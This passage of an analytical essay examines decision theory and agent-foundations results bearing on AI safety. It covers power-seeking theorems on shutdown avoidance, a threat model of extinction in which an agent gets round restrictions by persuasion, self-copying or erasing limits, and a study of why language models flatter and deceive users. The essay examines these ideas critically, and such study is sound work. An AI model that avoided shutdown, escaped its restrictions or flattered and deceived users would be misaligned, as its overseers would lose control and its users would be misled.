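The researchers suspect that people treat a near-perfect correlation as a cause even when they don't believe it is one. If so, the popularity of one-boxing partly reflects a mistake about the case rather than a view about what rationality requires. However, the extra questions may have pushed people towards two-boxing by drawing attention to possible errors, even though the machine had made two million correct predictions and no wrong ones. Either way, a judgment that changes so easily is weak support for a theory.

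People who agree with CDT's answer may not share its reasoning. A causal decision theorist who takes both boxes should still be pleased to learn that she had taken only one, since she would then almost certainly be rich. In the second study, however, 56 of the 61 people who took the $1,000 would rather have learned that they had taken it than that they had not.

Philosophers who are unsure which theory is correct still have to act. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist should follow evidential decision theory (EDT) where it conflicts with causal decision theory (CDT), even if they think CDT is much more likely to be correct, because the stakes are higher if EDT is true. Someone can accept this argument without deciding between the theories.

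### How language models answer

Language models are much more unanimous than philosophers. *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one boxing* reports that every model tested took one box. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* repeats the exercise with models from early 2026 and finds that they also choose to smoke in the lesion problem, the combination that FDT recommends. It also describes a December 2024 result by Oesterheld and other co-authors, who found that models were more likely to favour taking one box if they scored higher on questions about decision theory reasoning, or if they were more capable in general.

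One possible explanation is that better reasoners discover that taking one box is correct. Another is that more capable models have learned more of what people write about the problem. A commenter noticed that some models called the predictor "Omega", a name used on LessWrong, a forum where one-boxing is popular. If every model learned from the same discussions, their agreement is hardly better evidence than a single model's answer.

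Some theories may also be easier for language models to apply than others. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, reports a score of 93.8% on questions about evidential decision theory and 48.7% on questions about causal decision theory. These questions have right answers because a theory's recommendation in a fully described case can be worked out formally. Epoch AI scores models on 407 questions that test this sort of ability. It leaves out questions about which theory a model favours because they have no objectively correct answer.

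*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* gives a more direct reason not to treat models' preferences as evidence for a decision theory. After the model Kimi trained on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, its answers favoured causal decision theory more than before. The training changed Kimi's preference without giving philosophers any new argument for the theory.

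## When does a result about ideal agents carry over to real ones?

Thornley's theorems about shutdown take an agent's preferences as given. Another group of theorems concerns what an agent would probably do, assuming nobody knows its preferences. They grew out of instrumental convergence, an idea popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which holds that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying alive and acquiring resources, because these are useful for almost any goal. The theorems make part of this idea precise. Applying them to a trained AI system also requires several bridge principles, and most of the dispute about the theorems concerns those principles.

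### One final state or three

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it). A Markov decision process consists of

- a set of states,
- a set of actions,
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action,
- a reward for each state, and
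- a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent also knows which state it is in, so a policy only has to name an action for each state. In AIXI's environments, the next state can depend on the whole history.

Suppose a robot in a hallway can switch itself off permanently, or go through a door into a lobby and choose a red, green or blue room to stay in forever. If γ is very close to 1, the robot's total reward depends almost entirely on where it ends up. Nobody knows the rewards, so we draw one for each state independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each of the four final states is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of them lie beyond the door, so going through it is optimal with probability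 3/4. With 999 rooms, the probability would be 99.9%.

The result depends on γ, the weight the robot gives to future rewards. If γ is 0, the robot compares only the reward for being off with the reward for standing in the lobby, and the probability falls to 1/2.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

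V*(s) is the total discounted reward that the best policy would earn starting from s, and E averages over the possible reward functions. R(s) is the reward for s, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and can't affect it. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The lobby has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

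Optimal agents don't necessarily seek power in this sense. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With evenly spread rewards, the action that leads to less power is optimal with probability 2/3, because the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions.

### Swapping the rewards

The theorem holds without independent draws, though they make the arithmetic easier. Suppose being off is worth 10 and the three rooms are worth 3, 2 and 1, so the robot should switch itself off. If we swap the rewards for being off and for the red room, it should go through the door to the red room instead. The same swap turns any reward function that favours switching off into one that favours the door, and it never turns two different functions into the same one. So among all the ways of rearranging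 a given set of rewards, at least as many favour the door as favour switching off.

The general theorem requires that swapping some pairs of states turns the options after one action into some or all of the options after another. It also has conditions on which states the agent can reach by other routes. When these conditions hold, for every reward function, at least half of its rearrangements make the action with more options optimal.

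Half is a low estimate for the robot, because only six of the 24 ways to arrange 10, 3, 2 and 1 over the four final states give the 10 to being off. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a bound of three-quarters for a small environment that also has one shutdown state and three other places to stay. They suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

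A share of the rearrangements is not yet a probability, however. The probability depends on how likely each arrangement is, and it changes a great deal if we draw the robot's rewards in other ways:

| How we draw the rewards | Probability that going through the door is optimal |
|---|---|
| Independently from one distribution | 3/4 |
| As above, but the three rooms always share one reward | 1/2 |
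| Independently, evenly from 0 to 1 for each room and from 0 to 2 for being off | 3/8 |
| Being off always gets 1 and the rooms always get less | 0 |

The theorem is true in the bottom row too, because most rearrangements of those rewards would favour the door. But the robot has the rewards that it has, and it switches itself off. (Computer scientists have a similar problem in choosing typical inputs for an algorithm, which smoothed analysis handles by adding small random errors.)

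Turner and colleagues recognise this, noting that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage a harmful kind of power-seeking.

### From the robot to a trained system

Turner and colleagues state plainly that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Anyone who wants to predict this from the theorems needs at least three bridge principles:

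1. Training resembles drawing goals at random, so that goals which make up most of the rearrangements are also the likely ones.
2. Trained systems follow nearly optimal policies for their goals.
3. Power in the model corresponds to power in the world, and in particular to power over people.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad argues against the idea that training resembles a random draw. He imagines that he can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't show that he could easily have become one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, the vast majority of ways to rearrange the values would favour crime, but the extra options wouldn't make him any more likely to be a criminal. He thinks the same is largely true of a capable AI with reasonable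 training data.

Known training failures partly support him. In one experiment he describes, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys. It collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Its goal was wrong but clearly came from the training task, and randomly rearranging rewards would have been unlikely to produce it. This is not entirely reassuring, since a training task could also teach an agent to value resources or staying switched on. In that case, the evidence for power-seeking would come from how training works rather than from counting reward functions.

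The theorems have a more modest use that avoids some of these problems. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses random goals to represent ignorance about what an agent wants. If most goals make power useful, power-seeking is the default expectation, and developers need good reason to think that training has removed it before they deploy a system. Tarsney isn't sure how hard that will be. This is a sensible way to decide who has to produce evidence, but it gives a probability only to someone who knows nothing that favours one goal over another, and developers know what they trained the system to do.

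The count also depends on how the model divides the world into states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states representing harmless internal activities, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network. If we give the robot ten dream states instead of one off state, the best of its thirteen final states has a 3/13 chance of being a room, so the robot will probably enter Dreamland. By the same reasoning that made shutdown look unlikely, most agents would enter Dreamland if it were big enough.

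A defender of the theorems could accept this, but engineers could then remove the danger by building a Dreamland. A more natural reply is that no sensible agent would care much which sheep it was counting, so ten dream states should count for little more than one. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply but points out that it gives up the counting argument, because we can then no longer infer from the number of states how likely an agent is to avoid them. The defender might add that real-world outcomes, unlike dreams, differ in ways that matter for many goals. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about goals, and people valued the theorems because they seemed to need so few such assumptions.

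The assumption of near-optimal policies matters less. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that learned policies are rarely optimal and that the agent can't observe the full state in most real tasks. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies, and his work with Tadepalli replaces optimality with the much weaker condition that a decision-maker be "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its goal can redirect it from one outcome to another. For example, a robot that always heads for the final state with the lowest reward will also go through the door with probability 3/4, because the lowest reward is equally likely to be in any of the four places.

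An agent with limited knowledge may still value options differently from an optimal one. For example, some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't normally say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues deal with this by also defining power relative to the policies an agent knows how to find. By that measure, a place with five possible destinations may offer less power than a place with two, if the agent is unlikely to discover how to reach most of the five.

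The third bridge principle, that power in the model means power over people, is the hardest to defend. Thorstad points out that an agent with more power in the model is better placed to get what it wants, which might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. In the hallway example, there is nobody for the robot to disempower. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they admit they don't yet understand formally when this would happen.

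A harmful act may not be worth it to an agent, even if it would serve the agent's goals. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. A proof that they would avoid shutdown mostly bears on whether people could stop a system that was already trying to take over, and doesn't show that AI systems would want power that much.

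In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. Each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are four prizes, she waits on the first day with probability 3/4, because each is equally likely to be her favourite. So Gallow finds the same bias towards keeping options open that Turner and colleagues found.

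He then lets Sia choose instead between stopping, which keeps her alive and ends the game, and playing a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices later, Sia is more likely to play than to stop, other things being equal. A bias towards keeping options open is therefore not the same as a bias towards survival. Death closes off options in most situations, but someone has to check whether it does so in the decision at hand.

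Gallow also finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance and, in many cases, towards keeping her present desires. He thinks these biases give at most weak support to predictions of catastrophe, partly because an outcome can be more likely than an alternative and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

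### Changing the assumptions

Every model of an agent contains false assumptions, so modellers need to know which of them a result depends on. The biologist Richard Levins suggested in 1966 that they can find out by building several models that simplify the same system in different ways. If the models all give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them. In Levins's words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The method is now called robustness analysis.

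The effect of pesticides on predators and their prey is a standard example. In the simplest model, the average number of predators depends on how fast the prey multiply, and the average number of prey depends on how fast the predators die. A pesticide that kills both slows the prey's growth and speeds up the predators' deaths, so the average number of predators falls and the average number of prey rises. If the prey are pests, spraying can leave a farmer with more of them than before. The prey's share of the combined population also rises in models that limit how many prey the land can feed, so this increase in share doesn't depend on the unrealistic assumption that prey can multiply without limit.

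Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between false models need not be evidence of anything. If we knew that one of the models was true, we would know that anything they all implied was true, but we rarely know this. The models might agree only because they share a mistake.

Michael Weisberg's 2006 account of robustness largely answers them. He argues that the analysis supports a conditional claim: if a system has the structure that the models share, then, other things being equal, it will show the result. Modellers have to investigate separately whether a particular farm or fishery has that structure.

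The power-seeking results suit this treatment well because Tarsney derived similar ones from a different model. Turner and colleagues assume that an agent adds up discounted rewards from the states it visits. Tarsney uses decision trees that branch at each choice and each chance event, and lets the agent assign any utilities to the final outcomes. He measures power by the lotteries an agent can still choose between. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, an agent with random utilities is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept a small risk to reach it.

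Survival fits this model fairly well, because a living agent can either do nothing, as a dead one must, or do something else. Information fits too, since an agent that learns something without giving anything up can always act as if it hadn't learned it. But Tarsney admits that real choices are rarely so clear-cut, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others.

His results become weaker if a position only has to offer a copy of another's lotteries with the outcomes swapped, which is closer to the condition Turner and colleagues use. Consider an agent that can go up or down, and chooses again if it goes down:

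| Choice | Chance of outcome 1 | Chance of outcome 2 | Chance of outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, then left | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, then right | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down and then left is the same as going up, but with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped. Going down also offers a further lottery, but this only helps agents that would have gone down anyway. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will go up, and one that prefers outcome 2 will go down and then right. So if an agent is equally likely beforehand to prefer either outcome, it is equally likely to go up or down.

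Tarsney also proves that any notion of power that most goals favour must leave some pairs of options unranked. So in many situations, knowing that power is useful doesn't help predict what an agent will do. He expects it to help more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

The effects of changing the assumptions look like this:

| Change | What happens to the bias towards open options |
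|---|---|
| The agent seeks the worst outcome instead of the best | It stays the same |
| The agent has utilities over final outcomes instead of adding up rewards | It remains where one position offers everything another does and more, but can vanish where the match requires swapping outcomes |
| The agent can care about which choices it makes as well as what it gets | It remains in some sequences of choices, but can favour risking death |
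| The agent values all the rooms equally | It disappears when being off is equally likely to be better or worse |
| Being off tends to have a higher reward than the rooms | It can reverse |

So the bias doesn't depend on perfect optimisation or on a particular way of adding up rewards. But Turner, Gallow and Tarsney all treat outcomes as interchangeable before the agent's goals are known, and the bias can disappear without that assumption. Orzack and Sober's worry applies here, because the models share an assumption that may well be false of trained systems. In Weisberg's terms, the theorems support the claim that if training favours no outcome over another, agents will tend to keep their options open. Evidence about which goals training produces would add far more than another proof that treats outcomes as interchangeable. Researchers can get some of that evidence by measuring what trained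 agents do when they have a chance to avoid shutdown.

### A rocket aimed at the Moon

A model with badly wrong assumptions can still be good enough to check a particular argument. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) gives the example of a rocket. Alice is sure that her rocket will reach the Moon. Bob says that it will miss because it points at where the Moon is now, and it is too slow to get there before the Moon moves. A realistic model would need physics and mathematics that neither of them knows, but they can assess Bob's argument with a much cruder model, as long as it includes the directions of the rocket and the Moon, the Moon's movement, and the rocket's travel time.

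The Moon moves at about 1 km a second, so if the rocket flies in a straight line for three days, the Moon will have moved about 260,000 km along its orbit by the time the rocket arrives. The model ignores gravity, so it predicts the rocket's path poorly, but it shows that Bob has found a serious problem with Alice's plan. It also shows that the list of requirements was incomplete, because whether a faster rocket would miss depends on the size of the Moon, which takes about 29 minutes to move by its own radius. Kovarik and colleagues make the same point about the Moon's diameter, and say that their conditions are necessary for an informative model but not sufficient.

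They apply the method to the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. Testing it directly would be reckless, so they ask what a model would need in order to assess one common argument for it:

| Step in the argument | What the model needs | A model that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly, because ideas like happiness are hard to define in physical terms | Human concerns that are not basic ingredients of the model | One where the agent's two actions are "help" and "harm" |
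| A slightly wrong goal gives an agent reason to disrupt its surroundings, because almost anything can serve as a resource | Surroundings that the agent can alter or take apart | A virtual conference venue full of inert objects |
| Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their surroundings | An outcome that represents human extinction | A racing game where the worst outcome is a crashed boat |
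| A powerful agent could get round any restrictions | At least one of the ways round them that the argument describes | A model of the Earth inside the game Minecraft |

Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the ways round a restriction with a robot that is told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a helper, rub out the chalk, or discover something its designers never thought of. To represent at least one of these, a model needs other agents that respond flexibly, a way for the agent to copy itself, restrictions that are part of the environment, or workings unknown to the designers.

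They also require that whoever chose the model was honestly trying to represent the thing under study. Chess, for example, is a good model of the game people play, but not of a war between two medieval kingdoms. Finally, a rigorous argument needs a model that people can solve. Kovarik and colleagues take this to mean that an outstanding team of experts could find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal of interest and prove it is nearly optimal.

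The robot in the hallway is easy to solve, but it fails most of the other conditions. It has no people, nothing to take apart, and no outcome that stands for extinction. It does have what the argument about open options depends on, which is several outcomes and a choice that closes some of them off. We can therefore use it to check whether that argument works, but not whether a powerful AI would kill people.

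Each missing feature would make the model harder to solve. If happiness can't be a basic ingredient, the model has to describe people in enough detail for their happiness to depend on those details. If the agent can take almost anything apart, the modeller can't treat buildings and machines as fixed. A hundred blocks that can each be in place or missing give 2¹⁰⁰ states, more than a million trillion trillion. Other agents' strategies depend on what the first agent does. And if the restrictions are part of the environment, so are the parts of the agent that enforce them, which brings back the problem that AIXI is outside its environment.

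Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger, if it exists, because a model that met every condition could be too complicated to solve and experiments could be too dangerous. But their standard of solvability may be stricter than necessary. Turner and colleagues showed that most reward functions favour keeping Pac-Man alive, and they did not have to work out the best way to play for any of them. Swapping rewards let them prove something about a whole collection of strategies at once. But their method needs one set of outcomes to match part of another, and they point out that irregular chance events can spoil the match, so the method may not work in a world as messy as Kovarik and colleagues' conditions demand.

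Another possibility, which Kovarik and colleagues suggest, is to split the argument into parts and study each in a model simple enough to solve. The power-seeking theorems could then cover the part about keeping options open. But an agent that wants to keep its options open does not necessarily want to take apart what people depend on, so connecting the two would still require a further model or evidence about real systems.

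## Do these models ever make predictions that can be tested?

A few theories of ideal agents and ideal learners have produced predictions about systems that researchers can build, and some of those predictions have come true. But Altair said in 2025 that he had no theory to check yet, and one critic compared agent foundations to string theory, another field whose subject matter is largely out of reach of experiments.

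A successful prediction isn't always good evidence for a theory. The discovery of Neptune was good evidence for Newtonian gravity because astronomers calculated the planet's position before they found it, no rival theory predicted the same position, and a failure to find it there would have needed explaining. Defenders of an idealised model can explain away a failed prediction more easily, by saying that the real system wasn't close enough to the ideal.

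### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that seems to show that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have an internal representation of its surroundings. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that a machine could behave intelligently without such a representation by reacting to what it senses.

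They assume an environment with finitely many states, where every state is reachable from every other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent can always see which state it is in. Each goal it is given is either a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

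Let P be the probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. The theorem says that the agent's choices alone determine an estimate of P whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.3, n is 51 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.10. The bound is the same for an agent that is only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best one but faces goals with up to 451 subgoals. But if P is 0.001, the first agent's error could be almost 0.007, nearly seven times P itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about rare events.

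In the proof, an observer estimates a probability from the agent's choices between two goals. Suppose a robot can push a sticking door that opens 30% of the time. The observer asks for ten pushes and has the robot commit to one of two goals, that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. When r is 2, "more than 2" is the better bet, with a 62% chance. When r is 3, "at most 3" is better, with a 65% chance. An ideal robot switches from "more than" to "at most" when r reaches 3, and it would do this only if the door opened between about 26% and 36% of the time. With 100 pushes, the range shrinks to about one percentage point. A robot that makes mistakes may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less exact.

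Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the next step can be perfect at every one-step goal without its choices placing any useful limit on what the probabilities could be. The agent only needs to know which button is more likely to work in order to press the right one.

Richens and Everitt's earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), proves that an agent that adapts well to enough changes in the world must have learned what causes what. Their method also involves finding the point where the agent changes its decision. Suppose a man takes an umbrella only if rain is more likely than not, and it naturally rains on 20% of days. If somebody can make it rain, and does so with probability q, the chance of rain becomes q + 0.2(1 − q), which reaches 50% when q is 0.375. An observer who knows what the man wants and sees him start taking his umbrella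 at that point can work out the 20%.

The theorem holds for almost all decisions of this kind, as long as the decision doesn't affect the environment and the best choice depends on the probabilities. If the agent makes small mistakes, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the utility the agent loses. Richens and Everitt simulated 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables, to check how the error behaves.

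An agent needs more knowledge to cope with a changed world than to pursue new goals in an unchanged one. If it knows exactly how often a falling barometer goes with a storm, it can plan well with that alone. It needs to know that the barometer doesn't cause the storm only when someone pushes the needle down by hand.

### What the experiments add to the theorem

No experiment could refute these theorems, because if an observer failed to recover the probabilities from a real agent, that agent wouldn't have met the conditions. But an experiment can test the looser claim that agents which don't meet the conditions still reveal a model of their world.

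Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random actions in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on longer records learned to achieve longer goals. But every agent failed completely at some goals of every length, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. A simplified version of the recovery procedure still found the environment's transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem, except that n was now the length of the longest goals at which the agent did well on average.

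The experiment could have turned out otherwise, since the agents might have failed at exactly the goals that the procedure uses. It is therefore fair evidence that the result holds even when its assumptions don't, though only for small, randomly generated environments that the agent can fully observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to less general agents and to agents that can't observe everything, but that proof doesn't test the result on a robot or a language model.

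Brooks could accept all of this. Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean information that an observer can extract from the agent's choices, and they note that the agent may not use it for planning. An enormous table of reactions, if tuned well enough, would contain a world model in this sense even though nothing inside it made a prediction. The theorem shows that competence requires knowledge of the probabilities. Whether that knowledge amounts to a representation of the world is a conceptual question, and Brooks was mostly interested in that question.

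Richens and colleagues explain that the good regulator theorem of 1970 shows that, under strong assumptions, the best controller follows a deterministic policy. The theorem is widely taken to prove that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. But a deterministic policy could be to do the same thing in every state, and nobody would call that a model. Their own theorem improves on this because it recovers the true probabilities.

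### A fractal inside a transformer

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, learns by predicting the next symbol in a sequence. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used the theory of optimal prediction to work out what a transformer should contain after training, then looked inside one to check.

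One of their examples is a source that repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. A reader who knows this but starts at an unknown place in the sequence has to work out what kind of digit comes next. Bayes' rule gives these beliefs:

| Seen so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random digit | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
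| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After "1, 0" the reader is exactly as unsure about the next digit as at the start. But the next two digits can't both be 0 now, although they could have been at the start. An ideal predictor therefore has to distinguish the reader's beliefs at these two points, even though they give the same prediction for the next digit.

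Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Another source, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. The points for all its possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues predicted that this fractal would appear in the transformer's activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to its prediction. They trained a transformer on Mess3 and recorded its 64 activations for every possible input. They then used linear regression to find the two-dimensional slice of the activations that best matched the ideal beliefs, and the fractal appeared in that slice.

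Shai and colleagues tested whether the regression could have found almost any shape, since it had 64 numbers to choose from. They shuffled the beliefs so that each input had the wrong one, and the regression put every point in the middle of the triangle. When they fitted it to 20% of the original data, the fractal still appeared in the other 80%. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so it didn't come from the design of the network.

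This is about as close as the field has come to a prediction like that of Neptune, whose position astronomers calculated before they found it. The shape follows from the theory and the source, so nobody could adjust it to fit the network, and it would be very surprising to find it by chance.

Mess3 does little to show whether the network represents full beliefs or only its probabilities for the next symbol, because the two have much the same geometry. Better evidence comes from a source that produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Many different beliefs about this source give the same prediction for the next digit. Ideal beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the distances between the network's representations, while next-digit predictions accounted for only 31%.

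For this source, though, the pattern was missing from the network's final layer and from every other single layer. Shai and colleagues found it only when they joined the activations of all the layers. Their explanation, that the final layer only has to deliver the next prediction and can drop distinctions that matter later, is sensible. But a theory is harder to refute if it doesn't predict where the pattern will be.

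The theory of optimal prediction doesn't require the pattern to be linear, either. Someone has hand-built a transformer that predicts the same source perfectly but represents its beliefs in a way that linear regression can't find. So if the regression had found nothing, that would have refuted only the further guess that training produces linear representations, not the theory. The experiments support the theory and the guess in combination.

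Later work has supported it too. Shai and colleagues cite a test that found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) addresses a question they left open, how a transformer calculates its beliefs, but it seems to come partly from the same team and so isn't an independent check. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) is a more demanding test. It uses sources whose simplest description requires the mathematics of quantum theory, or of theories that go beyond it, and compares the resulting geometry with a rival based on ordinary approximations. The activations of both transformers and recurrent networks fitted the quantum or post-quantum geometry substantially better.

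All of Shai and colleagues' sources had between three and five hidden states and two or three symbols. A modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens, and ideal beliefs about natural language would need more dimensions than the network has, so it would have to compress them. The theory does not yet cover how. If researchers looked for belief geometry in a large language model and didn't find it, they could reasonably attribute the result to compression.

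### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Cole Wyeth, who worked with Hutter on joint AIXI, has replied to the string theory comparison with a prediction of his own. AIXI uses Solomonoff's prior, which defines an ideal way to predict any computable sequence. Wyeth says he predicted that language models would be reasonably good at continuing sequences drawn from this prior without extra training, and that they apparently are.

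He also mentions a 2025 result by Peter Bloem, who trained a model on a task resembling Solomonoff's before training it on text. The early training improved its predictions of text. Wyeth takes the two findings together as some evidence that language models approximate Solomonoff induction, but he calls the link "very loose" and says he is working on a better example.

He is right to be cautious. By his account, the prediction came first, which gives the result some weight as evidence. But "reasonably good" doesn't specify what score would have counted as a failure. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so every language model falls short of it somewhere, and a defender could blame any poor result on limited computing power.

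Rival explanations are also easy to find. Solomonoff's prior favours short programs, and many of these print something simple and repetitive, so a model that had only learned to spot repetition would do fairly well. A harder test would use a sequence such as 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, where each digit is 1 if the binary form of its position (counting from 0) contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A short program can print this sequence, but it never settles into a repeating cycle. Even this test would be inconclusive, because the sequence is well known and a language model may have seen it. Bloem's result is similarly ambiguous. It fits the idea that text and the outputs of random programs share some deep structure, but also the more mundane idea that practice on any structured data helps.

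### Rational agents with the wrong model

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious claim to have tested such a theory. It tries to explain why language models flatter their users, make things up and sometimes deceive, even after training meant to stop this. It proposes that a model may be choosing rationally given a picture of the world that it can't correct. The mathematics comes from the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo, who studied agents whose hypotheses leave out the truth.

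In the flattery example, the agent can agree with a user's mistake or correct it. It believes that the probabilities of each action paying off add up to 1, so it can't consider that both might usually pay off. If agreeing really pays off 60% of the time and correcting 80%, an agent that always agrees learns the 60% figure, concludes that correcting would pay off only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects learns the 80% figure, concludes that agreeing would pay off only 20% of the time, and keeps correcting. Both habits are stable, even though agreeing pays off less often.

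If agreeing works 20% of the time and correcting works 40% of the time, neither habit is stable. An agent that agrees infers from its 20% success rate that correcting would work 80% of the time, so it switches. It then finds that correcting works only 40% of the time, infers that agreeing would work 60% of the time, and switches back. The theory predicts that honesty is the only lasting outcome when correcting works more than half the time and agreeing works less than half the time.

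Xu and colleagues tested this on six models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. In each run, a model answered 50 questions from users with false beliefs, such as that the earth is flat. It could see its last ten choices and their scores, and its instructions were to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score". The researchers tried 100 combinations of the two probabilities, running each one ten times. The models were reliably honest in the predicted region, varied a lot from run to run when both actions scored well, and switched most often when both scored badly.

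The theory came with sharp boundaries at 50%, and the results broadly respect them. An agent that knew the true probabilities would always choose the better action, so the experiments do count against that as a description of these models. But Xu and colleagues go further and say that their framework "uniquely predicts" the switching. It doesn't. Consider a creature of habit that repeats whatever just worked and changes whenever something fails, with no beliefs at all:

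| How often agreeing and correcting pay off | An agent that knows the probabilities | Xu and colleagues' theory | The creature of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | Always corrects | Always corrects | Corrects 80% of the time, switches in 32% of rounds |
| 60% and 80% | Always corrects | Settles on either | Corrects 67% of the time, switches in 27% of rounds |
| 20% and 40% | Always corrects | Keeps switching | Corrects 57% of the time, switches in 69% of rounds |
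| 80% and 20% | Always agrees | Always agrees | Corrects 20% of the time, switches in 32% of rounds |

This rule also switches most when both actions are poorly rewarded. It doesn't fit everything, since the models were almost perfectly honest where the rule predicts agreement a fifth of the time. A rule that switches slightly less readily fits better. It keeps an action as long as that action has recently been rewarded more than half the time, and otherwise tries the other one. This produces all four of the theory's outcomes without any false belief about how honesty and agreement are related.

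An agent can also get stuck on the worse action without having a false model of the world. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) describes a simple rule that tries each option once and then always takes the one with the best average so far. If correcting fails on its only trial and agreeing succeeds, correcting has an average of zero and the rule never tries it again.

Another experiment makes the switching harder to interpret. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), three models chose repeatedly between two options that each paid off only occasionally. With little randomness in their settings, they switched after a loss just 3% to 9% of the time. If poor rewards alone caused oscillation, these models should have oscillated. Xu and colleagues could answer that the models had no reason to believe that one option must be good if the other is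 bad. That may be right, but then their prediction depends on what a model believes, which they assumed instead of measuring.

An experimenter could test fairly easily whether a model holds the belief described in the theory. After a run of rewards for correcting users, the experimenter could ask the model how often agreeing with them would be rewarded. A model that holds the belief has to give a low figure, while one that only repeats what was rewarded could give any figure.

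### Telling an agent what to believe

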